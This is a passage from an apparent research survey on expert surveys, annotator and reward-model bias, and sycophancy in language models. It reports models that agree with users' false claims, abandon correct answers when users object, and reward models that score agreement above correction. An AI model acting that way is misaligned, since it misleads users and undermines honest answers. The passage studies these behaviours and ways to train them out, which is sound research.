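Gordon and Dahl use a generous definition of consensus, in which an economist who answers "uncertain" does not count as disagreeing. They counted it as consensus when 54% of the panel rejected a claim about the Federal Reserve's effect on growth and 41% were uncertain. Under a stricter definition, which requires everyone to give the same answer (agree, disagree or uncertain), 30% of answers differed from the most common one.

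Gordon and Dahl also found more agreement on topics that economists had studied more. The share of uncertain answers was 25 percentage points lower on topics with a large literature than on topics with none, and the share of answers against the consensus was 8 points lower. They judged the size of each literature themselves. They also looked for rival camps by testing whether the same group of economists kept disagreeing with the rest, and found none.

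The $9 poll came after the period they studied and does not fit the pattern. Economists have studied the minimum wage for decades, yet the panel split almost evenly. Economists also disagree about what the studies show. Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, find this more puzzling than the disagreement among the studies themselves. They read the evidence as pointing strongly toward job losses for less-skilled workers. Richard Thaler of Chicago, answering the panel's question that same year, thought the literature suggested minimal effects.

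### Philosophers on moral questions

The largest survey of philosophers is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report in full. They invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. Respondents could accept a view, lean toward it, endorse several views or write in their own. These are the shares who accepted or leaned toward each answer on three moral questions:

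- **Eating animals in ordinary circumstances:** 48% thought it permissible to eat meat. Another 27% chose vegetarianism and 18% veganism.
- **Abortion in the first trimester, with no special circumstances:** 82% thought it permissible and 13% impermissible.
- **Capital punishment:** 75% thought it impermissible and 18% permissible.

A developer who adopted majority views would have fairly clear answers on abortion and capital punishment but hardly a clear one on eating meat. Among all respondents, 45% chose vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 49% of specialists in normative ethics, so the more common view could depend on which group the developer asked.

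The choice of group matters far more for some other questions. Among philosophers of religion who took a side, 78% were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Whether the model learns that God exists therefore depends on whether the developer defers to specialists or to the whole profession. Bourget and Chalmers point out that their data cannot show whether belief in God leads people to study the philosophy of religion or studying it leads them to believe. Specialists' opinions deserve extra weight only if their study leads them to believe, and does so by improving their judgement.

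The 82% majority on abortion has a similar problem. Belief in God had a correlation of −0.65 with the view that abortion is permissible, which is very strong for survey answers, and only 19% of respondents were theists. Part of the majority may therefore reflect who becomes a philosopher rather than what philosophers have learned about abortion. Elga described the same kind of cluster in his example of Ann and Beth, whose views on abortion came with views on souls and much else.

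Professional training doesn't make moral answers very stable either. Bourget and Chalmers asked about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it toward one person, and about a similar case in which the five can be saved only by pushing a man off a footbridge. Most respondents would divert the trolley but would not push the man. Among those who would not push him, 84% of those who saw the trolley question first would divert the trolley, compared with 67% of those who saw the footbridge question first. Bourget and Chalmers found few other order effects of this size, but a training label for the trolley case would partly reflect the order in which the questions were asked.

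The survey's response rate was 23%. Women were less likely to respond than men, and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely to respond than other philosophers. When Bourget and Chalmers corrected for gender and specialism, relatively few results moved by more than 3 percentage points, which makes the low response rate less worrying. They could not correct for differences they had no data on, such as political views.

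Bourget and Chalmers do not offer the survey as a guide to the truth, since they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. Sycophancy researchers have mostly been interested in the survey's questions rather than its results. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues gave language models some of these questions along with a user's biography. They scored whether a model sided with the user, regardless of what philosophers thought.

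### Giving many teams the same data

A survey records that experts disagree but not why. They may disagree because they have read different studies. To rule this out, researchers have given many teams the same data and the same question.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Each team reported an odds ratio, which is 1 if skin tone makes no difference and 2 if the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and the other nine found no significant effect. The teams used different statistical models and controlled for different variables, such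 as a player's position. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior expectations readily explained the differences in their results.

In a larger experiment, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The teams estimated more than 1,200 statistical models. About a quarter of the results showed a significant fall in support, 17% showed a significant rise, and the rest did not differ significantly from zero. Of the teams' conclusions, 61% rejected the hypothesis, 26% supported it, and the remainder were that it could not be tested with the data. Breznau and colleagues recorded every analytical decision they could identify, but these decisions explained less than 5% of the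 variation in the numerical results.

These experiments make the gap between the two California wage studies less surprising, since careful teams can differ that much without either making an obvious mistake. A developer who takes the preferred answer from one good study may be picking one result from a wide range. The experiments may exaggerate the problem a little, because the teams had less time and less at stake than in their own research.

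### Whether researchers' politics affect their results

If disagreement among experts came from random differences in method, a developer could average their results to get a roughly neutral answer, but averaging would not remove a political lean that most of the experts shared.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, looked for such a lean in the immigration experiment. They had usable answers from 158 researchers in 71 teams, whom the organisers had asked about their views on immigration policy before they began. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it had a more positive effect on support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to find a more negative one. Borjas and Breznau traced the gap to research design choices. Other participants had scored each team's methods without knowing the results, and teams with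 strong views in either direction received lower scores.

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but traced the association to a coding error. The error in effect left out 80 data points from four teams, and these contradicted the ideology hypothesis. Auspurg and Brüderl conclude that the association is not robust. Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* accepts the criticism but allows that immigration research may be biased in ways this study failed to document.

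If Auspurg and Brüderl are right, the experiment gives little reason to think that politics drives researchers' results. It would also have had trouble detecting a modest effect, because so few participants favored restriction. Borjas and Breznau wrote in City Journal that half of the participants wanted looser immigration laws and fewer than one in ten, at most 15 people, wanted stricter ones. This imbalance is a problem for surveys whether or not the original finding holds up, because a poll of these researchers on what immigration law should be would show far more support for loosening it than for tightening it.

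### Whom to ask, and what nobody has asked

A developer who still wants to use expert opinion has to decide who the experts are. The Clark panel consists of well-known economists from a few universities. *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, a post on the blog Bet On It, objects to Gordon and Dahl's conclusion for this reason. It cites a broader survey in which economics professors who voted Democratic often gave quite different answers from those who voted Republican. In that survey, 49.3% opposed raising the minimum wage. The questions were about what the government should do, so some of the gap between the parties probably comes from values and would not appear on a question about employment alone.

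People with an interest in the answer can also commission their own surveys. In 2026 the Employment Policies Institute, an advocacy group, polled American economists about steep increases in the minimum wage, and Fox News' *Economists warn $30 minimum wage could kill jobs, spike prices* reported broad scepticism. Most economists may well be sceptical of a $30 minimum wage, but the poll is weak evidence of what they think about a moderate increase. A careless annotator could easily use it to contradict a user who supports a moderate increase.

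Most questions that users ask have never appeared in an expert survey. The Clark Center's topics follow the news, and recent ones include Social Security funding and city-owned grocery stores in New York. Bourget and Chalmers left out questions from non-Western traditions because they could not find any that were familiar enough to their respondents and suited multiple choice. A developer could try to infer the missing answers from existing ones, but experts often refuse to do this themselves. Larry Samuelson of Yale commented in 2015 that existing estimates gave little insight into raising the minimum wage as high as $15, and Eric Maskin of Harvard had a similar doubt. The panel's vote on $9 is therefore a poor basis for an answer about California's $20 minimum. A developer could instead have a language model predict the panel's votes, which would take little work, but the model's own opinion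 could then be presented as the experts'.

Experts can also all be wrong together. Gordon and Dahl attribute the high level of agreement to economists reading the same evidence. If so, Goldman's point about shared sources applies to the panel, and polling more economists will probably not reveal an error that the published studies share.

Surveys are more useful for deciding whether to treat a question as settled or open. The 98.7% agreement among climate experts is good evidence that a preferred answer should not treat the cause of global warming as open. On the $9 minimum wage, the 13 to 12 vote is good evidence that a preferred answer should not present either view as the economists' view. A developer can use surveys this way without treating a percentage of experts as a probability, which is a separate problem for calibration training.

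### When expert opinion changes

Even a clear expert consensus may change while a model trained on it is still in use. In a 1978 survey of American economists, 90% of respondents agreed that minimum wages substantially reduce employment among low-wage workers, according to Bloomberg figures that FEE quotes. The survey's wording and sample differ too much from those of the later polls to measure the change, but no poll in the table above comes near 90%.

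Opinion can change much faster than that. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that, for some constant c greater than zero, no algorithm can solve every case in fewer than about 2^(cn) steps. Computer scientists had used it as a working assumption for about 25 years.

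In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log(n)). The exponent divided by n is 1/√log(n), which shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the new algorithm is faster for large enough n, whatever value of c the hypothesis assumed. The refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow described in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

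Many results in complexity theory have the form "if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can solve this other problem faster than a certain limit". Those statements are still correct, but they no longer give reason to believe in the limits. Some of the other problems may still be as hard as people thought, but researchers now need different arguments to show it.

Suppose that in September 2026 an annotator had written a preference pair about a user who believed that 3-SAT has an algorithm of this kind. The preferred answer would have told the user that this was very unlikely and that most of the field assumed the opposite. Most complexity theorists would probably have approved of the pair, which would have looked like a textbook example of anti-sycophancy data. By November, a model trained on it would have contradicted users who were right, and its training would have made it slower to give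 way when they objected.

Philosophers' opinions change much more slowly. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of people who took their survey in both 2009 and 2020, and most views gained or lost less than 2 percentage points. Labels from the survey would stay current for longer, though this does not make them more likely to be true.

A developer can reduce the problem by attaching a date, a panel and the exact wording to each label, and by training the model to report them. The model would then say "In a 2013 poll, 13 of 38 economists agreed", which will still be true after the next study of wages, instead of "economists think", which may not be. For fast-moving subjects, it is probably better to train the model to search for current expert opinion before it contradicts anyone.

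## Audits of whose opinions preference data and reward models carry

A developer without a suitable survey can let annotators judge answers to contested questions. Researchers can then audit the preference pairs, or compare the reward model's scores for test answers. Annotators may favour a particular position, such as the view that minimum wages eliminate few jobs, or whatever answer agrees with the user. Either preference can become much stronger in the trained model than it was among the annotators.

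### How a small majority can become near unanimity

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer an answer that expresses view A on the minimum wage, and 40% prefer an otherwise identical answer that expresses view B. For the Bradley–Terry formula to give A a 60% chance of winning, the gap between the two scores must be

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41

The penalty that then keeps the assistant close to its starting model is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. Shapira and colleagues give a formula for the model that best trades score against penalty. With two possible answers and a penalty of size β, it implies

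odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If the starting model states each view half the time, the odds before training are 1. With β = 0.1, the odds after training are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the assistant states view A about 98% of the time. With β = 1, it would state A 60% of the time, as the annotators would.

| Annotators who prefer A | Trained model states A, if it began at 50% | Trained model states A, if it began at 10% |
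|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 14% |
| 55% | 88% | 45% |
| 60% | 98% | 87% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

A model that gave the majority's answer 50% of the time before training would give it 69% of the time after training on preferences split as narrowly as the economists' 13 to 12 vote on the $9 minimum wage.

Shapira and colleagues also show that training changes little when the starting model nearly always gives the same answer. A starting model's answers probably vary more on contested questions than on arithmetic, so the annotators' opinions can have more influence on them.

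The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the annotators' proportions exactly, that training continues until it reaches the best trade-off, and that the two answers differ only in the view they express. Real answers also differ in length, clarity and tone, which may matter more to annotators than a mild political preference. The 98% is therefore the result of training under idealised conditions, not a forecast for any actual model.

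### When annotators differ for reasons nobody recorded

A 60% preference for A could mean that every annotator picks A six times in ten, or that 60% of them always pick A and the rest never do. The preference data look the same in both cases unless somebody has recorded who the annotators are and what they think. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context and shows that ordinary preference learning handles it by applying a voting rule, the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

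Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers about the minimum wage. One says it eliminates few jobs, one says it eliminates many, and one presents both views.

- 55 annotators like "few jobs" best, then the balanced answer, then "many jobs".
- 45 annotators like the balanced answer best, then "many jobs", then "few jobs".

If every pair of answers appears equally often, the balanced answer wins 72.5% of its comparisons, "few jobs" wins 55%, and "many jobs" wins 22.5%. The reward model gives the balanced answer the highest score, although most annotators prefer "few jobs" to it. If the developer leaves out the "many jobs" answer, "few jobs" wins the only remaining comparison by 55 to 45 and gets the higher score. Dropping an unpopular answer thus changes which opinion the model learns, even though the annotators' opinions stay the same.

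Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A developer could take a wide range as a sign that annotators may have applied different standards.

Hiring more annotators does not remove a bias that most of them share, just as averaging experts' results does not remove a bias that most of the experts share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that the same holds for annotators who work under stress, but they have no results yet.

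There is some evidence that annotators' views affect their labels. In the work that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review, Sap and colleagues found that annotators' beliefs and identities influenced which language they marked as toxic. Santy and colleagues found that language-processing datasets and models align disproportionately with the views of Western, white, college-educated and young people.

### Political lean in reward models

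In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to opinion poll questions with Americans' answers. Models tended to lean right before fine-tuning and left afterwards. Those models are long out of date, but the result raised the question of which part of fine-tuning caused the shift, since developers usually train for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together.

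In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, each pair on the same topic and as similar as possible in style and length. They then scored the statements with three open reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

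They also trained new reward models to tell true statements from false ones, using four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, school science, questions that tend to draw out false answers, and obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. None of this data included annotators' choices between political views. Left-leaning statements again scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and base model size.

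The lean varied by topic. Both sets of reward models favoured left-leaning statements on climate, energy and labour unions, and right-leaning statements on taxation. On the minimum wage, Fulay and colleagues' regression results imply that the preference-trained models scored the left-leaning statement about 0.6 points higher. If that gap came from annotators, the Bradley–Terry formula would put about 65% of them on the left-leaning side, but this is a rough estimate because the three reward models do not share a common scale. In the truthfulness-trained models the gap was only about 0.01 points, compared with 0.23 for labour unions, so training on facts alone seems to have produced almost no lean on the minimum wage.

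### Which Americans the reward models resemble

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used a different method and got different results. It took 493 of the poll questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected, scored every answer option with seven open reward models, and converted the scores into percentages. It then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, on a similarity scale from 0 (as far apart as possible) to 1 (identical).

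The seven reward models most resembled people from the American South with less formal education. They ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. Instructing them to represent a particular group did not overcome these differences.

This is hard to reconcile with a leftward tilt, especially since both audits seem to have included two of the same reward models, UltraRM and one from OpenAssistant. The similarity measure may partly explain the discrepancy. If a reward model gives the same score to all four options on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", its similarity is 1 with a group that splits evenly among the options and 0.5 with a group that unanimously strongly agrees. A group with divided opinions can therefore rank highly even if the reward model has no preference for its views. This would also help explain why groups with more extreme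 ideologies ranked low.

The paired statements are better evidence of a lean, because they compare two sides directly. But GPT-3.5 wrote both sides and may have made one more persuasive. Neither audit is strong enough to support a claim such as "reward models hold the opinions of Democrats".

### Why reward models might lean left

Left-leaning annotators may well account for some of the lean in the preference-trained models, but neither audit recorded the politics of the people who labelled the training data. Annotators' political preferences also can't explain the lean in models that learned only from true and false statements.

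Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations for the lean in those models. The first was political content in the factual collections. They found it in about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. The second was that false statements and right-leaning statements might share some feature of style, such as more frequent use of "not". To test this, they trained a simple model that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean on the facts written by language models but showed no clear relationship to the results on the other three collections.

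Another possibility is that some of the left-leaning statements are better supported. A reward model that recognises true statements should prefer the claim that humans are warming the planet, and that preference is not a bias. Climate was among the topics where the preference-trained models leaned most strongly. But accuracy does not explain the lean on labour unions well, because much of that dispute is about values, and it was the topic where the truthfulness-trained models leaned furthest left.

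The lean could also come from the base model, which is trained on a great deal of political text before any annotator is involved. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. More generally, the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement, and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. The underlying language models had the same difference before they became reward models.

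Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. This makes the base model a serious candidate for the source of political lean, though the experiment does not prove it, because love and freedom are not party positions. It is also the only one of these explanations that could easily account for both of the results from Fulay's team. If the lean does come from the base model, a developer who carefully balanced the annotators' politics could still get a reward model that leans.

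### Whether annotators reward agreement

Politically balanced preference data can still teach sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues note that a reward model can learn that agreement is good even when the data cover both sides of an issue. For example, annotators might prefer responses that agree with the user, whether the user supports or opposes the minimum wage.

Sharma and colleagues looked for this pattern in HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowdworkers' choices from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They then used a regression to estimate each feature's effect on the annotators' choices, holding the others constant. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently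 one of the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest, and annotators also rewarded truthfulness.

In the calculation above, a 56% preference for agreement would grow to 92%, but real training was less predictable. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The reward model also gave higher scores for truthfulness and other qualities, which sometimes worked against agreement.

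The way an answer disagrees also affects its reward score. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that either corrected the user or agreed convincingly. The reward model scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher in 45% of cases.

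Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether annotators also reward agreement when it is unwarranted. They calculate a margin by taking how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative and subtracting how often it was less agreeable. They class a claim as contested if there is evidence on both sides, experts or reasonable people disagree, and there is no established consensus. Their example is the claim that remote work is more productive. Claims that rest on faith or values have a separate label, so "eating meat is wrong" might not count as contested.

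| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Factual, valid | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Factual, contested | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall effect weak. In all three datasets the most common result was a tie, in which both answers were equally agreeable, and many of the positive margins were for valid claims, where agreement is appropriate. A weak average effect may still be harmful. Excluding ties, annotators chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are close to the 60% that training could turn into 98% under ideal conditions.

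The margins for contested moral claims are more worrying than the average margin. A user who describes a quarrel and asks who was right has usually given only one side of it. Annotators in two of the three datasets clearly tended to prefer the answer that took the user's side.

### How the collection method may explain the gap

The three datasets come from different tasks. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own questions. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment's annotators chose among four answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a Chatbot Arena user may pick the answer they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more explicitly about values.

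In a related conjecture, Shapira and colleagues expect reward models to be more sycophantic when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, because that person shares the user's misconceptions. The large margins in Chatbot Arena fit this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in topics, users and the models that wrote the answers. Ties made up 70% of comparisons in Community Alignment and 40% in HH-RLHF, so annotators in Community Alignment had fewer chances to reward agreement.

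If the conjecture is right, the same annotators could train a model both to agree with users and to take a position. Suppose 60% of a site's users support a higher minimum wage, and everyone votes for the answer that matches their own view. Votes from users who state their opinion in the prompt would train the model to agree with whoever is asking. On neutral questions, the votes would split 60 to 40 and train the model to support a higher minimum wage. An audit that measures only agreement with users would miss this second effect.

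### AI judges and teacher models

A language model can replace the human annotators, but its judgements depend on its training and its instructions, including any guidelines from the developer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how such instructions can go wrong. They chose 20 values that sound desirable, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading criteria for each without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views. Those for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

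They then trained copies of a small Llama model with judges that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the emphasising judges agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the suppressing judges. The gap was small but had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. The researchers had picked values that were likely to cause problems, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows how a judge's criteria can encourage sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice.

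AI models also act as judges in these audits. GPT-4 judged which answers matched the user's views in Sharma and colleagues' study, and Gemini judged which claims were contested in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study. Gemini matched the majority judgment of three human researchers on whether an answer agreed inappropriately in 92% of 299 test items. But if a grader wrongly treats a settled question as contested, the audit will misclassify agreement with a false claim.

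Teacher models that write the answers can have a larger effect than a judge's criteria did in that experiment. The DPO stage raised OLMo 3's rate of abandoning correct answers from 12% to 32%, according to Blank and colleagues. When one teacher writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the score that best explains the labels is

r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two teachers would write answer y. DPO therefore teaches the student whatever distinguishes the teachers, including differences the developer never intended to teach. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers. The ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation among the students.

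An ordinary audit would have found no problem with the OLMo 3 data. Only 11 of its roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of these showed the model wrongly giving in. The preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When just one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method flagged as most suspicious did not reduce the sycophancy.

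In principle, the same formula applies to a teacher's opinions about minimum wages, even if none of the pairs mention wages. Researchers could test this fairly easily with existing open models.

### The dispute over which training stage is responsible

Studies from the second half of 2026 disagree about whether sycophancy mostly arises in preference training. If it does, developers should concentrate on the preference pairs. In August, Blank and colleagues traced the increase in OLMo 3's sycophancy mainly to the DPO stage. Yang and colleagues tested the same model and two others, and concluded that preference training was probably not the main cause. On their test of user pushback, DPO raised OLMo 3's sycophancy rate by only 3.3 percentage points, from 60.5% to 63.8%.

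In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have been measuring two behaviours with different origins: deference to a claim included in the prompt with the question, and capitulation, or dropping an answer after the user objects to it. They tested 13 models from five families, including base models trained only to predict text.

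They also separated how far a user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model already held its answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer odds of 20 to 1 over a wrong one, and a user's claim divides those odds by 5. The odds are still 4 to 1, so the answer doesn't change. If the odds had started at 3 to 1, the same claim would have changed the answer. Later training made models hold their answers much more firmly, so they could look less sycophantic without giving the user's claim any less weight.

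On this measure, every base model already showed deference, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable stranger's did. Capitulation mostly appeared after further training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models usually kept their answers. Every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, regardless of how firmly it had held them.

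This explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases, which doesn't fit the claim that capitulation is largely absent before later training. The gap might exist because their simulated users made stronger objections, some with citations, or because base models often produce garbled text that is hard to grade.

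The three studies do agree that the original DPO stage of Tülu 3, another open model, slightly reduced capitulation. But when Blank and colleagues replaced the DPO answers with answers from a highly sycophantic teacher and a much less sycophantic one, the same stage more than doubled capitulation. Who or what wrote the training data therefore seems to matter more than which kind of training stage used it.

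Most of these tests use factual questions. The exception, from Yang and colleagues, measures how often a model takes the user's side on politics, philosophy and language research. All three base models did so about 72% of the time, and the finished models 92% to 94%. OLMo 3's largest increase, from 82% to 94%, came in a final training stage that rewards answers a program can check, so annotators' preferences are unlikely to have caused it directly.

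They may still have contributed indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that many of the fine-tuning examples were generated by leading companies' models, which had already gone through preference training. One company's annotators could therefore influence another company's model through text that contains no preference labels.

### Getting from a pattern to a cause

An audit of labels can show that annotators tended to choose agreeable answers, but not that they chose them for being agreeable, because those answers might also have been longer or better written. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for 22 other features, which helps, but a regression cannot adjust for unmeasured features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the human preference data they audited, so their margins do not measure how much sycophancy training on that data would produce.

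Audits of reward models have a similar limitation. A lean toward one side of the minimum wage debate could come from the annotators, the base model or the wording of the test statements, and the scores look the same in each case.

A better test would start with one set of answer pairs about contested questions and record the opinions of everyone who labels them. Some annotators would judge answers to their own prompts, and others would judge answers to strangers' prompts. Researchers would then train copies of the same two base models on each group's labels. If the trained models' opinions varied with the annotators' opinions, that would be direct evidence that opinions leak from annotators into models. If they varied with the base model instead, changing the annotators would do little to help.

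## Experiments in training models not to follow the user's opinion

Developers can try to reduce sycophancy without asking annotators to judge contested questions. One method trains a model only on claims that the developer already knows to be true or false, in the hope that it will learn to disregard users' opinions on all questions. Another uses the model's own answer to a neutral version of the question as the preferred answer. Both have reduced agreement with users, but most of the experiments used questions with known answers. Training against sycophancy can also make a model less willing to accept good evidence.

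### Training on claims with known answers

Wei and colleagues tested the first method in 2023 on four versions of PaLM, a long-outdated Google model. Google had already trained all four to follow instructions, which had made the smallest repeat the user's opinion 26% more often on questions about philosophy, politics and language research. The researchers also wrote 2,500 obviously wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The larger models rejected nearly all of them when the prompt contained no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with the sum.

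The researchers then built training examples in four steps:

1. They took a text and its label from one of 17 public datasets and turned them into a claim. The sentence "this movie is great" has the label "positive sentiment", so it gives one true claim (that the sentiment is positive) and one false claim (that it is not).
2. They added an invented user with a random name, age and university, who agreed or disagreed with the claim at random.
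3. They set the correct answer as the target, whatever the user thought.
4. They took 100,000 examples, deleted the user from each, and asked every model about the bare claims. If a model misjudged a claim, they removed it from that model's training data.

Because the opinions in the second step are random, the user is right about half the time. A model that always agreed or always disagreed with the user would therefore get only about half the training examples right. Only a model that judged the claim itself could get them all right. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) uses the same idea for preference pairs about trivia. The preferred reply corrects the user when they suggest a wrong answer and agrees when they suggest the right one. Without the pairs in which the user is right, the model could learn to disagree every time.

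The fourth step is a filter that keeps the model from learning to guess whenever a user gives an opinion. A model may learn to do this if it cannot tell whether a claim is true, because the targets then look random to it. One of the 62-billion-parameter models behaved erratically on the false sums without this filter but rejected almost all of them with it.

The method therefore requires claims for which the developer has a correct label and the model can already work out the answer. Contested claims such as "a higher minimum wage destroys jobs" have no agreed label, so they can't enter the training data. This removes one way for opinions to leak into the model, because nobody marks a view on wages as correct. It also means that any effect on contested questions has to come from generalisation.

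After 1,000 steps of training, the models agreed with users less often on the opinion questions. The average fall across philosophy, politics and language research was 4.7% to 10.0%, depending on the model. The largest falls were on language research, where the test prompts closely resembled the training prompts. Three of the four models also learned to reject the false sums almost every time, whatever the user thought, but the smallest model began to accept all of them.

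### What less agreement shows when no answer is right

On the false sums, less agreement is plainly an improvement. It is harder to interpret on a political question. Suppose half of users hold each of two views. A model follows the user's view in a share f of its answers, opposes it in a share g, and ignores it in the rest. When it ignores users, it still agrees with half of them by chance, so

agreement rate = f + (1 − f − g) / 2 = ½ + (f − g) / 2

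If the agreement rate falls from 80% to 70%, f − g has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. This could mean that the model now follows users in 40% of its answers instead of 60%, as the developer wanted, or that it still follows them in 60% and now opposes them in another 20%.

The balanced training data makes the first explanation more likely, because disagreeing with users would not have helped the models. But Wei and colleagues did not test whether their trained models would agree with a user who was right. They considered using correct sums for this, but found that the models could not reliably recognise correct sums even without a user's opinion.

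They did check whether training had changed the models' own views, by deleting the user's biography from each opinion question and counting how often the answer would have matched the deleted opinion. The rate was close to chance before and after training, so they concluded that the models' stances had not changed. This check could easily have missed a change. The political sample in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* comes from the same collection. In that sample, always giving the liberal answer would match 53% of users, so a complete reversal of the model's politics would change the score by only six points.

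Testing a model with both stances on a question gives more information than testing it with one. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, a model agreed with one stance on remote work in every trial and with the opposite stance in 10%. If it deferred to users equally often on both sides, it did so in at most 10% of trials and never disagreed just to oppose them. Nearly all of its agreement therefore came from its own view of remote work. A developer who ran this test before and after training could see whether the model had become less deferential, more contrarian or different in its opinions.

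### Training a model to answer as if it had not seen the opinion

Consistency training does not need labels. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) start with a pair of prompts. The clean prompt contains only the question. The wrapped prompt adds something that should not affect the answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" They then train the model to treat the wrapped prompt as it treats the clean one, and compare three ways of doing this.

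The output method, which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works on the model's replies. The model first answers the clean prompt, and the developer stores that answer, y. Training then minimises

loss = −log π(y | wrapped prompt)

where π is the probability that the model gives answer y. The loss is smallest when the model is certain to repeat its clean answer after reading the user's opinion. The answers have to come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues used answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on ordinary exam questions fell from 90% to 66%.

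The activation method works on the model's internal calculations. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. Let h(l, t) be the activations at layer l and position t in the model being trained, and let h₀(l, t) be those of the starting model. The method minimises

loss = average over l and t of ‖h(l, t; wrapped) − h₀(l, t; clean)‖²

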